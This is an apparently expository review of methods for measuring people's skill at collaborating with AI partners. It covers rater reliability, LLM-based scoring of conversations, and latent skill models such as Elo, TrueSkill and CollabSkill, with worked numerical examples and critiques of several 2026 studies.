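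Agreement varies by setting. Moorthy and colleagues cite a study in which raters who watched videos without knowing who was operating reached an agreement of 0.81. But in *Evaluation of a Modified Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills Tool*, which adapted OSATS for stitching children's wounds, agreement was only fair and scores didn't rise significantly with experience. A coordination researcher who adapts a respected scale to a cooking game would therefore need to retest it.

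Marinescu and colleagues had two experts use OSATS to rate anonymous videos of the ten surgeons who exposed blood vessels in a synthetic chest. The expert surgeons averaged 23.5 points and the novices 18.9. This difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.061), but it came much closer than the difference in time for the same surgeons (*p* = 0.614).

The published test statistics imply that the groups differed by about 1.4 standard deviations in ratings and 0.3 in time. This favours ratings, but with five people in each group, the two measures could easily be equally good at telling the groups apart. A checklist did little better than time (*p* = 0.515), probably because the novices already averaged 9.4 out of 11 on it.

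The intraclass correlation was 0.82 for OSATS and 0.575 for the checklist. These figures are for the average of two raters' scores; for a single rater, they would be about 0.69 and 0.40. The version of the correlation that Marinescu and colleagues used also ignores any constant difference in severity between the raters. This is harmless when both raters score everyone, but if each had scored half of the surgeons, the half with the stricter rater would have looked less skilled.

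Raters can also judge skills that have little to do with manual technique. In *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation*, 12 raters judged surgeons' decision-making and situational awareness in 40 videos of appendicitis operations. The ten lowest-rated operations averaged 260 logged events and the nine highest-rated averaged 237, with median times of 24 and 22 minutes respectively. Neither measure differed clearly between the groups, so the raters seem to have responded to something that time and activity counts mostly don't capture, though whether it was skill depends on how good the ratings were.

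### Observers who judge what a player knows

People can also judge what a player knows or is about to do. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded the ASIST programme to develop AI that can make such judgments and use them to help teams. For the programme's first study, a team led by Huang (2023) built a search-and-rescue task in the video game Minecraft and used human observers as a standard for the AI.

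Players first took a competency test of 14 small tasks, such as pressing buttons and turning on lights. The plan was to remove anyone who failed to finish it twice. A test like this can't rank good players, but it makes it less likely that a low score just reflects trouble with the controls. The players' answers to a questionnaire about their gaming experience correlated at only 0.19 with their mission scores, too little to distinguish from zero. (Everyone had played Minecraft before, which would weaken the correlation.)

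Each of the 57 players then searched a damaged building alone in three ten-minute missions. Saving a green victim took 7.5 seconds and earned 10 points. Saving a yellow victim took 15 seconds and earned 30, but yellow victims died after five minutes. A device beeped once outside a room with only green victims and twice outside a room with at least one yellow victim.

The researchers told a third of the players about both the points and the beeps, a third about the points only, and a third about neither. The groups' average scores were 398, 366 and 342, respectively. Scores therefore depended partly on what the researchers had told players, so the score alone would be a misleading measure of skill.

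Three graduate students who had worked on the project for over six months watched the 171 recordings. They had to infer which training each player had received and predict whether the player would save each victim who came into view. They could pause a recording but not replay it. Three research teams built AI systems to do the same tasks.

| | Inferring the training | Predicting the next rescue |
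|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 62% | 67% |
| AI system 3 | 75% | 70% |
| AI system 6 | 64% | 76% |
| AI system 7 | 80% | 96% |

Random guesses about the training would be right 33% of the time. The 67% for rescues is harder to interpret because always guessing green would be right 71% of the time if a player saved all 24 green and 10 yellow victims.

The AI systems had some advantages over the observers, who had only the video. The systems used event logs and survey answers, and their developers could train them on data from the study. The observers could hear players say which victims they planned to save, but this may have misled them. Some players said "yellow" and then saved a green victim they came across, because it would have been hard to find again.

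### Can observers who are often wrong serve as a criterion?

Huang and colleagues already knew each player's training and could see whom each player saved. They used the observers only to show how well people do at the same task, which doesn't require the observers to be accurate.

The observers inferred the training correctly only 62% of the time. Treating their answers as the truth would therefore be a mistake, because it would penalize an AI that was always right and give a perfect score to one that copied all their mistakes.

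Checking how well the observers agreed with each other wouldn't have revealed their mistakes. Kappa was 0.52 to 0.62 between pairs of observers, but 0.39 to 0.48 between each observer and the truth. Kappa between observers would have been about 0.18 if their mistakes had been unrelated, so they were evidently making many of the same ones. Adding more observers with the same habits would have helped little.

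Some of these mistakes may be due to the standard, which was the researchers' record of what they had taught each player. Players could also learn during the missions. An untrained player who worked out what the beeps meant would behave like a trained one, and an observer who correctly judged that the player knew the meaning would be counted as wrong.

No record shows a person's true skill, so ratings may still be the best criterion available. Random rater errors are manageable because they weaken correlations by a predictable amount. If a proxy correlates at 0.5 with skill and the ratings have a reliability of 0.7, the proxy will correlate at about 0.42 with the ratings (0.5 × √0.7).

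Shared bias is a more serious problem because it can make a proxy look more or less valid than it is. Researchers can guard against it by comparing ratings with a result that doesn't depend on watching the person. Moorthy and colleagues describe a study in which the quality of trainees' finished work correlated with their OSATS ratings. In a cooking game, a researcher could check whether highly rated players get better results with AI partners they haven't played with before.

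### Scoring collaboration with language models

*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project that measures collaboration, creativity and critical thinking through conversations with AI teammates. In the collaboration test, a person works with three AI teammates for half an hour on a group task, such as preparing for a debate.

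An ordinary conversation may reveal little, because if everyone agrees, nobody has to show how they handle conflict. The researchers therefore give a single language model the scoring scale and have it write the lines for all three teammates. To test conflict resolution, the model can make one teammate keep objecting to the plan until the person has shown how they deal with the objection.

The researchers recruited 188 people aged 18 to 25 and analysed 373 conversations. When the model steered towards conflict, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution, and when it steered towards project management, 92% contained enough to score that skill. Both rates were clearly higher than with unsteered teammates. Just telling people to pay attention to the skill made no clear difference.

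Two education experts scored some of the conversations from 1 to 4, or marked them as lacking evidence. After several rounds of practice to align their scoring, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45 to 0.64. Agreement between the experts and a language model was similar.

This agreement is partly by design, because the researchers fitted a statistical formula to convert the model's 20 ratings of each message into the experts' scores. They tested the formula on conversations not used to fit it, but the same experts had scored those too. The result suggests that the model can replace one of these experts, but not that the experts' scores are right.

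In a separate creativity test, 280 students designed a news segment based on a short story. The researchers used 100 submissions to improve the scoring and the other 180 to test it. Kappa between the AI and the experts was 0.66 on individual items, while their total scores correlated at 0.88. Totals tend to agree better because errors on different items partly cancel out.

Globerson and colleagues acknowledge that reports from managers or teachers would be stronger evidence, but consider them largely impractical to collect. Instead, they had Google's Gemini model imitate people at set levels of collaboration skill and checked whether the scoring recovered those levels. The scoring was more accurate when the conversation was steered. However, Gemini also played the teammates and did the scoring, using the same scale throughout. A test like this can reveal faults in the system but can't show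 that the scale measures how well people collaborate at work.

Language models may also avoid extreme scores. In *CLARA* (2026), a model scored collaboration on a 100-point scale. Its conflict scores had a standard deviation of 12.5, compared with 19.4 for people's scores. This narrower spread could make good and bad collaborators look more alike than they are.

The model's scores differed from the human average by 8.8 points, while individual people's scores differed from each other by 10.3. This 14% smaller difference doesn't by itself show that the model rates better than a person, because averaging cancels some of the human raters' errors. If each average came from two people, a model exactly as error-prone as a person would differ from the average by about 13% less than people differ from each other.

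### Cost and delay

Rating a short game takes less time than rating an operation, but rating many games still takes many hours. If 100 people each play four 80-second rounds of Overcooked and two raters watch every round, the viewing takes about 18 hours in total. Having two people watch all the ASIST missions would take 57 hours.

Shorter videos can reduce the time experts spend on rating. In *Concordance between expert and nonexpert ratings*, 13 surgeons rated full and condensed videos of six operations, and the editing made no clear difference to their scores. With so few operations, though, the study could have missed a small effect.

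Untrained raters are cheaper still. In *The effect of video playback speed on surgeon technical skill perception*, Kelly, Petersen and colleagues (2020) paid online workers about 10 cents to rate a video, and cited earlier work in which such crowds matched surgeons' pass or fail decisions. But *RAUL* (2026) cites research in which crowd scores correlated poorly with experts' scores for ureteroscopy, a procedure in which a surgeon guides a camera through the urinary tract. Crowds may do better when mistakes are easy to see, such as a dropped peg or a burnt soup, than when they are harder to notice, such as a badly timed handover.

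If an AI partner has to adapt during the game, researchers could avoid the delay of human rating by rating recordings in advance and training a model to predict new players' ratings. *SurgSkill-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on a similar task, predicting the average OSATS score that two or more experts gave to each surgical video. A model trained this way can rate players quickly, but it will learn any biases that the raters share.

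### Are raters swayed by speed or success?

If raters score players higher because they are fast, checking speed against those ratings is circular. Kelly and colleagues tested whether speed affects ratings by changing the playback speed of ten videos in which five experts and five novices moved pegs with surgical instruments. Forty online workers rated each version on a scale from 4 to 20.

Every increase of 0.4 in playback speed raised the experts' ratings by 0.72 points and the novices' by 0.24. At those rates, doubling the normal speed would add 1.8 points for an expert and 0.6 for a novice. The experts' scores for depth perception, use of both hands and care with tissue rose at almost the same rate as their scores for efficiency. Since the movements were identical, speed was influencing the ratings.

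The novices gained less than the experts, so the raters didn't reward speed alone. Kelly and colleagues suggest speeding up videos to make the two groups easier to tell apart. But the result is a warning for researchers who want to validate speed as a proxy for skill, because speed itself can affect the ratings. As a precaution, they could repeat the experiment with their own raters, or show the raters a series of still images from each game and ask about the player's choices, so that the raters can't see how fast the player moved.

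The team's result may influence raters. If a strong AI partner wins the game, a rater may give the person credit for it. To limit this, researchers can hide the score, stop the video before the end and show each person playing with several partners. These steps won't fully solve the problem, because a strong AI can also make its partner's choices look better by rescuing the bad ones.

### Disagreement about good teamwork

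Raters may disagree because they value different things. If one prefers players who give clear orders and another prefers players who adapt quietly, the average of their scores describes neither opinion well.

In *CLARA*, raters' scores differed by an average of 20 points on the "context" dimension but only 6.4 on "constructive". A researcher could report each dimension separately and rely more on those where raters agree. Describing good and bad play for each dimension, as OSATS does, would also help, as would deciding in advance which kind of teamwork the study is about. If raters still disagree, the researcher can check whether the study's conclusion holds under each rater's scores.

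### Rating a sample to check a cheap signal

Researchers can have experts or trained observers rate a sample of performances instead of all of them. In a trial of 3D vision in robotic surgery, *Added value of 3D-vision during robotic pancreatoduodenectomy anastomoses in biotissue (LAEBOT 3D2D)*, one person rated every performance and a second rated a random sample of 20. Researchers can also use ratings of a random sample to check a count, a completion time or a language model's score.

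*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared language models' labels of AI agents' teamwork with human labels for 40 messages. Two people each labelled a different 20 messages, and their labels matched the models' for 33 of the 40 (82.5%, kappa 0.81). Agreement was lowest for messages about sharing and seeking information (4 of 7), which suggests that those labels need more work. Because the two people labelled different messages, the check doesn't show whether they would have agreed with each other.

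Expert ratings of a random sample can also correct a count of skilled players. Suppose a study labels 300 of its 500 players (60%) skilled because their logs show many deliveries, and experts then rate a random sample of 50.

| Label from the log | Players in the sample | Experts call skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Unskilled | 20 | 4 (20%) |

The label matches the experts' judgment for 37 of the 50 players, or 74%. A better estimate of the share of skilled players is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. This corrects the overall share but does not identify which of the other 450 players are mislabeled.

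A small sample gives only a rough estimate of agreement. With 40 messages, the 95% interval ran from 70% to 92.5%, and halving its width would take about four times as many messages. The sample should also include enough games with every AI partner. If one AI makes most of the deliveries itself, the delivery count will understate the skill of the people who play with it, and ratings of games with the other AIs won't reveal the error.

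## Models that estimate skill from many results

A chess rating measures skill without anyone having to watch the player. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, each player has a single number. The difference between two players' numbers gives the score that player A should expect against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

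After the game, each rating moves in proportion to how far the result was from this expectation. Suppose a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700, and a rating can move by at most 20 points a game. The lower-rated player's expected score is 0.24. A win would raise that player's rating by about 15 points (20 × 0.76), and a loss would lower it by about 5 (20 × 0.24).

A *latent skill model* is any statistical model that treats skill as an unseen quantity and estimates it from many results. Nobody can observe a player's skill directly, but each game gives a little evidence about it.

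Test psychologists use the same idea and call it *item response theory*. A person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty, as in the equation for accuracy given earlier. The curve is the same as Elo's, with the question in place of the opponent. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points, and an advantage of that size gives an expected score of 73% in either system.

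Accounting for difficulty lets researchers compare people who did different tasks. If one person gets half of a set of hard questions right (difficulty +1) and another gets 70% of a set of easy ones right (difficulty −1), the first person's estimated ability is 1 and the second person's is about −0.15. Van der Linden's model of speed and ability is the same type of model.

Elo's approach has to be extended for team games, because a team's result doesn't show how much each player contributed. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel did this in *TrueSkill(TM)*. Their system stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, so a newcomer's rating can change much faster than a veteran's. It assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its members' skills, and infers individual skills from the results of many different teams.

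TrueSkill learns only from wins, losses and draws, so it treats a narrow win the same as a large one. *Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning* (Graepel, 2012) extended it to use scores. Coordination researchers need a model that uses scores because a person and an AI making soup together have a score but no opponent.

### Splitting a score between a person and an agent

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, apply this approach to office work that people do with AI agents. They assume that

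score = agent's skill + person's skill + noise.

The noise covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck. Each skill estimate starts as a guess with a variance, which is the square of the typical error, and every session updates the estimates.

Suppose the skill estimates for a person and an agent both start at 35 with a variance of 100, and the noise in their joint score has a variance of 50. The model predicts a joint score of 70, but they score 90. It divides the extra 20 points in proportion to the variances, which add up to 250. The person and the agent each get 40%, or 8 points, and the model attributes the other 4 to noise. Both skill estimates rise to 43.

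The same person then scores 70 with a new agent that also starts at 35. This is 8 points below the 78 the model predicted.

| Estimated skill | Person | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| After scoring 90 with the first agent | 43 | 43 | 35 |
| After scoring 70 with the second agent | 40.7 | 44.5 | 31.2 |

The second agent's estimate falls more than the person's because it was less certain to begin with. The first agent's estimate rises by 1.5 points even though the agent has done nothing more. After the first session, the model had a fairly certain estimate of what the person and the first agent could do together, but not of how much each contributed. Now that the person's estimate is lower, the model attributes more of the 90 to the first agent.

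The model can make that last adjustment only if it stores how the two estimates are linked. The measure of this link is their *covariance*, which is −40 after the first session. A simpler program that stored only an estimate and a variance for each participant would leave the first agent's estimate at 43.

Shao and colleagues keep all the covariances. Their main text explains the update for one person and one agent, but their appendix describes a single calculation over every person and agent in the study.

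### Why people have to work with several agents

The second session adds information that the first could not. The first session sharply reduces the model's uncertainty about the person's and agent's combined skill, but leaves its uncertainty about the difference between their skills unchanged. A hundred more sessions by the same pair wouldn't reduce that uncertainty either.

The same problem affects whole studies. If one group of people works only with a strong agent and another only with a weak one, a gap in scores could come from the agents or from the people. Ana and Ben were hard to compare for this reason, since each had a different AI. If Ana had also played with Ben's AI, a researcher could have used her two scores to see how much the AIs differed, and then compared her with Ben.

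These models can compare people who haven't all worked with every agent, as long as a chain of shared partners connects them all. Chess ratings can similarly compare two players who have never met but have opponents in common. Longer chains make comparisons less certain because each link adds noise.

Even with perfect overlap, the model can't show whether a person is more skilled than an agent, because adding 10 points to every agent's estimate and subtracting 10 from every person's would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. In the study, sessions averaged 78.6 points, and the agents' estimates averaged about 73. Every estimate started at zero, and the agents' estimates could move much further from it because each agent took part in far more sessions than each person did, so their high average doesn't mean that the agents did nearly all of the work. Shao and colleagues rightly advise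 comparing people only with people and agents only with agents.

### Ninety-three workers and five agents

Shao and colleagues recruited 93 freelance workers in the United States, who completed 386 sessions. In each session, a worker used a randomly chosen agent for a task from their own line of work, such as preparing a spreadsheet for a trip to Istanbul. Three of the agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, run in a text terminal. Claude Cowork uses the same AI model as Claude Code but has a desktop interface for people who don't program, and Manus runs in a web browser.

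The researchers also had the three terminal agents do the tasks alone.

| Agent | Estimated skill with people | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 77.2 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 75.2 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.6 | not tested |
| Gemini CLI | 70.0 | 79.4 |

The first column covers only the agent's share of the score, so the two columns can be compared by rank but not by size. The ranking of the three terminal agents reverses from one column to the other. Codex also beat Claude Code on three public benchmarks of agents working alone. The researchers conclude that an agent's strength alone is a poor guide to how well it works with people.

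Claude Cowork may be better than Claude Code, but the evidence is weaker than the model's estimate suggests. The model puts the probability that Claude Cowork is better at over 99.9%. The researchers then repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time drawing 386 sessions at random from the originals, with repeats allowed. Claude Cowork came first in only 71.3% of these samples.

An unrealistic value for the noise seems to explain the contradiction. The published correlations and group averages imply that session scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With about 77 sessions per agent, an agent's average would typically be off by 2.6 points, which is more than the 2-point gap between the top two. Yet the model's uncertainty for each agent's estimate is only about 0.15, which implies a noise value of about 1 point per score. With realistic noise, the probability that Claude Cowork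 is better would be about 70%, close to the resampling result.

### What the workers' scores show

The workers' estimated skill correlated at 0.297 with their experience of AI, which Shao and colleagues call practical experience. The measure was a single survey question about familiarity with products such as ChatGPT, with four possible answers. A correlation of this size means that about 60% of the more familiar half would also be in the more skilled half. (The paper gives *p*-values of both 0.041 and 0.010 for it, and the second fits the 76 people who completed the surveys.)

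Differences between tasks could have produced some of this correlation, because the model, unlike item response theory, has no term for task difficulty. The agents were assigned at random, so no agent should have had much harder tasks than the others. But workers did tasks from their own occupations. If legal tasks are harder to score well on than office administration tasks, lawyers will look less skilled at working with AI. Any occupation with easy tasks and many ChatGPT users will strengthen the correlation.

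The researchers also compared the workers' results with those of the same agents working alone. The top quarter of workers beat the agent 74% of the time, and the bottom quarter 27%. This comparison is partly circular as evidence for the skill estimates, because they came from the same sessions. Even if everyone had been equally skilled, the workers with the luckiest sessions would have landed in the top quarter and beaten the agent more often. A fair test would estimate each worker's skill from some sessions and compare results in the others.

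### Is the score itself sound?

A latent skill model takes its input scores as given. If the grader rewards polished formatting over correct figures, the model's estimates will measure skill at formatting.

In this study, one AI agent wrote a marking scheme for each task, and two others, based on Claude and Gemini, scored the finished work from 0 to 100. To check this method, Shao and colleagues graded 135 pieces of work and compared the results with scores based on official, human-written marking schemes. The correlation was 0.66 for all 135 pieces and 0.72 after they excluded three outliers.

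That is reasonable agreement for open-ended work, but it leaves plenty of room for error. As with human raters, a consistent preference would do more harm than random errors, and a Claude-based grader might favour work done with Claude, which both top agents use. The solo results are evidence against this, because the same grading method ranked Claude Code last of the three terminal agents when they worked alone. Repeating the ranking with graders from companies whose agents aren't in the study would still be worthwhile.

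### Estimating solo and collaborative skill separately

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, estimates people's skill at a task separately from their skill at working with an AI, because a single score can't distinguish the two. It analyses an existing dataset in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered three questions alone, and later answered others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

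Their model uses the equation from item response theory twice. When a person works alone, the chance of a correct answer depends on

solo skill − difficulty alone.

When the person works with an AI, it depends on

collaborative skill − difficulty with AI.

In this model, collaborative skill means overall ability when working with the AI. It therefore includes some of what the person could do alone.

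Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 for people alone and 0.5 for people with AI. Someone with a solo skill of 0.5 and a collaborative skill of 1.5 has a 38% chance of getting it right alone and a 73% chance with the AI. Someone with the same solo skill but a collaborative skill of 0.5 has a 50% chance with the AI.

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether it helps to estimate two skills per person by comparing this model with one that gives each person a single skill. The two-skill model was better at predicting answers left out of the fitting, and the difference was about five times the margin of error. The improvement per answer was small, around half a percent in the probability assigned to what the person actually did. But single answers depend heavily on luck, so even a correct model of skill can improve such predictions only a little.

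The size of the difference between the two skills is less certain. The earlier correlation of 0.34 comes from a model fitted to data in which most people answered only three questions alone. A person with a 55% chance of answering each question correctly has about a one in four chance of getting all three right or all three wrong, so three answers are a very rough measure of solo skill. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64.

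The second figure deserves more weight. If it is right, about 72% of people in the top half for solo skill are also in the top half for collaborative skill, compared with 61% if the first is right. A solo test would then be a better guide to how well people work with an AI.

Even so, solo and collaborative skill don't appear to be the same. The 95% interval for the higher correlation runs from 0.48 to 0.79. The square of a correlation is the share of variance in one measure that the other explains, so even at 0.79, solo skill would leave 38% of the variance in collaborative skill unexplained. At 0.64, it would leave 59% unexplained.

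Some of that gap may have nothing to do with AI. When the researchers estimated solo skill separately from two rounds of solo questions, the two estimates correlated at 0.82. People's performance evidently shifts somewhat between rounds even when they do the same kind of work, so it may be more appropriate to compare 0.64 with 0.82 than with 1.

### Working out what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann suspected that collaborative skill involves working out what the AI knows and what it needs to be told. They had a language model score people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this, such as giving background, asking the AI to check a line of reasoning or pointing out a mistake.

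People with higher scores did better with the AI, and this link was clearly stronger than the link between scores and performance alone. The AI also gave better responses on questions where people showed more of these signs than they usually did. A fixed difference between people, such as years of experience with chatbots, can't explain why the same person gets better answers on one question than on another.

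However, the scores correlated only modestly (0.22) with the part of collaborative skill that solo skill doesn't predict. They also come from the messages themselves, so a clear message might get both a high score and a good response even if its author gave no thought to what the AI knew. The researchers controlled for the length, spelling and complexity of the messages, but acknowledge that these controls can't settle the question. An experiment could, by teaching half of the participants to consider what the AI knows.

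### When the AI only gives advice

The researchers also analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply to the AI. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less accurate people with advice were than people working alone.

| Task | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
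|---|---|---|
| Judging book reviews | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Judging beer reviews | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Logic questions | +24.7 | −14.2 |

People with advice did worse than people alone on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong. But in the chat study, people improved even on questions the AI usually couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann take this difference as a sign that conversation creates gains that advice doesn't.

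The two studies aren't quite comparable. In the advice study, the AI showed everyone a wrong answer to each of those 23 questions. In the chat study, the researchers counted a question as one the AI couldn't solve if the AI answered it correctly no more than half of the time, so it may still have given many people the right answer. The studies also used different tasks and AI systems. An experiment that gave people the same wrong answers with and without a chance to reply would be more convincing.

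In the advice study, people differed a great deal in how readily they followed the AI, and on two of the three tasks this varied almost as much as their judgment did. Suppose Nina always follows the AI, while Omar ignores it and is right 75% of the time. Nina will look more skilled than Omar if the AI is right 84% of the time, but less skilled if it is right 65% of the time. A model that gives each of them a single skill with AI will therefore rank them differently depending on which AI the researcher used.

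### Do skills simply add up?

Both studies assume that a person's contribution is about the same whatever the partner or task. Riedl and Weidmann tested part of this assumption by checking whether some people gained more from the AI on hard questions and others on easy ones. They found no sign of this pattern, and their method would probably have detected even a fairly small effect.

But the simple version isn't quite right, according to another of their models. Solo skill counted only about half as much when people had an AI to help them, and collaborative skill counted slightly more on questions the AI was good at. Allowing for such effects improved the predictions only slightly.

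The assumption can fail badly in a cooperative game. In Forced Coordination, each cook depends on the other, so the slower one may limit how fast the pair works. Suppose Eva can handle ten soups a game and Tom five, and each plays some games with a fast AI and some with a slow one.

| Soups per game | Fast AI (up to ten) | Slow AI (up to five) |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 10 | 5 |
| Tom | 5 | 5 |

Eva makes five more soups than Tom with the fast AI and the same number with the slow one. If they played equally often with each AI, an additive model would estimate a difference of 2.5 soups, which is wrong for both AIs. If they played mostly with the slow AI, the estimated difference would be close to zero. A researcher can detect this problem by checking whether the model's errors follow a pattern, such as always predicting too few soups when both partners are strong.

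### Learning, luck and outdated partners

The model used by Shao and colleagues also assumes that skill stays the same throughout a study, so the order of the sessions doesn't affect its estimates. A worker who scores 60, 70, 80 and 90, and may be learning, gets the same estimate as one who scores 90, 80, 70 and 60 with the same agents and may be getting tired.

A model can allow for changes in skill if the study measures people more than once. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues estimate each person's ability before the AI was available, then add an estimated change to get their ability afterwards. Nearly everyone improved, and people who started with lower ability improved more. But the uncertainty ranges for individuals were wide, so the estimates are much more informative about the group than about any one person.

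A common weakness is having too few results per person. The freelancers completed about four sessions each. Suppose lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 10 points and all other variation had a standard deviation of 20, which would roughly match the spread of the scores. The average of four sessions would then have a reliability of 0.5, and it would take 16 sessions to reach 0.8. These models can pull uncertain estimates towards the average, which prevents some large errors but can't make up for the missing information.

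Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about any one person's rank because the typical error in estimating a person's solo skill was about as large as the differences between people. Shao and colleagues warn against using their estimates to screen workers.

The AI partners in these studies are also out of date. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and even the agents in the freelancer study used models from around the start of 2026. Someone who was good at catching GPT-4o's arithmetic mistakes may have little advantage with a model that rarely makes them. A researcher can add new agents to an existing statistical model if some of the same people work with them, but should also check that people who did well with the old agents still do well with the new ones.

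### Adding time and activity logs

Latent skill models can use other information besides scores. *TrueSkill 2* (2018) reports that skill ratings in online shooting games became significantly more accurate when the model also used information such as players' experience, how many opponents they killed and how often they quit.

An extra signal can also help split the credit for a team score. In the earlier example, the person and agent who scored 90 together now both have a skill estimate of 43. If a log of the person's play gives a skill estimate of 55, with an error variance of 120, the person's combined estimate rises to 47. The agent's falls to 40.3, because a more skilled person would need less help from the agent to reach 90.

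This calculation is valid only if errors in the log are unrelated to errors in the score. A count of deliveries would often break that condition because deliveries earn the points. A lucky game would raise both numbers, and the model would count the same luck as two separate pieces of evidence of skill. Time spent on routine steps in a separate solo round would be a safer addition.

The model also has to assume the right relation between the signal and skill. Wu and colleagues combine accuracy and time by assuming that more able people are both more accurate and faster. If someone takes longer over each puzzle and gets more right, the two signals roughly cancel and their estimated ability hardly changes. Van der Linden's model avoids this by estimating speed and ability separately, so researchers can check whether the two are correlated.

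Some kinds of activity predict a session's score better than others. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to check the freelancers' logs for the 11 behaviours in Anthropic's AI Fluency Index. The number of behaviours in a session correlated at 0.26 with its score, while the number of messages had almost no relation to it (0.05). This gives the index some of the outside support it had lacked. The best single predictor was whether people said who the work was for. Sessions where they did averaged 84.7 points, compared with 68.1 for the rest, although some tasks may have made the audience easier to state.

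More detailed logs can support more detailed estimates. Tisnikar and colleagues tested their method for inferring what a partner can do on 225 cooking games by 15 people. They had blocked some of each player's ten possible abilities, such as handling tomatoes, so they could check the method's estimates against the abilities each player actually had. GAMMA's hidden code is much harder to check because its numbers have no set meaning.

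The first version of the method compared each person's play with a single ideal plan for each possible set of abilities. After five games, it got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on which ones were blocked, while random guessing would get about half wrong. People with the same abilities often chose different strategies, so their play frequently matched none of the plans closely enough for the method to update its estimate. A second version compared their play with many reasonable plans for each set and got 27% to 39% of the abilities wrong.

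A log of people's actions can improve an estimate of their skill, but only if the model accounts for factors other than skill that affect those actions. The simplest way to test whether the log helps is to fit the model with and without it and compare how well each version predicts people's performance with new partners.
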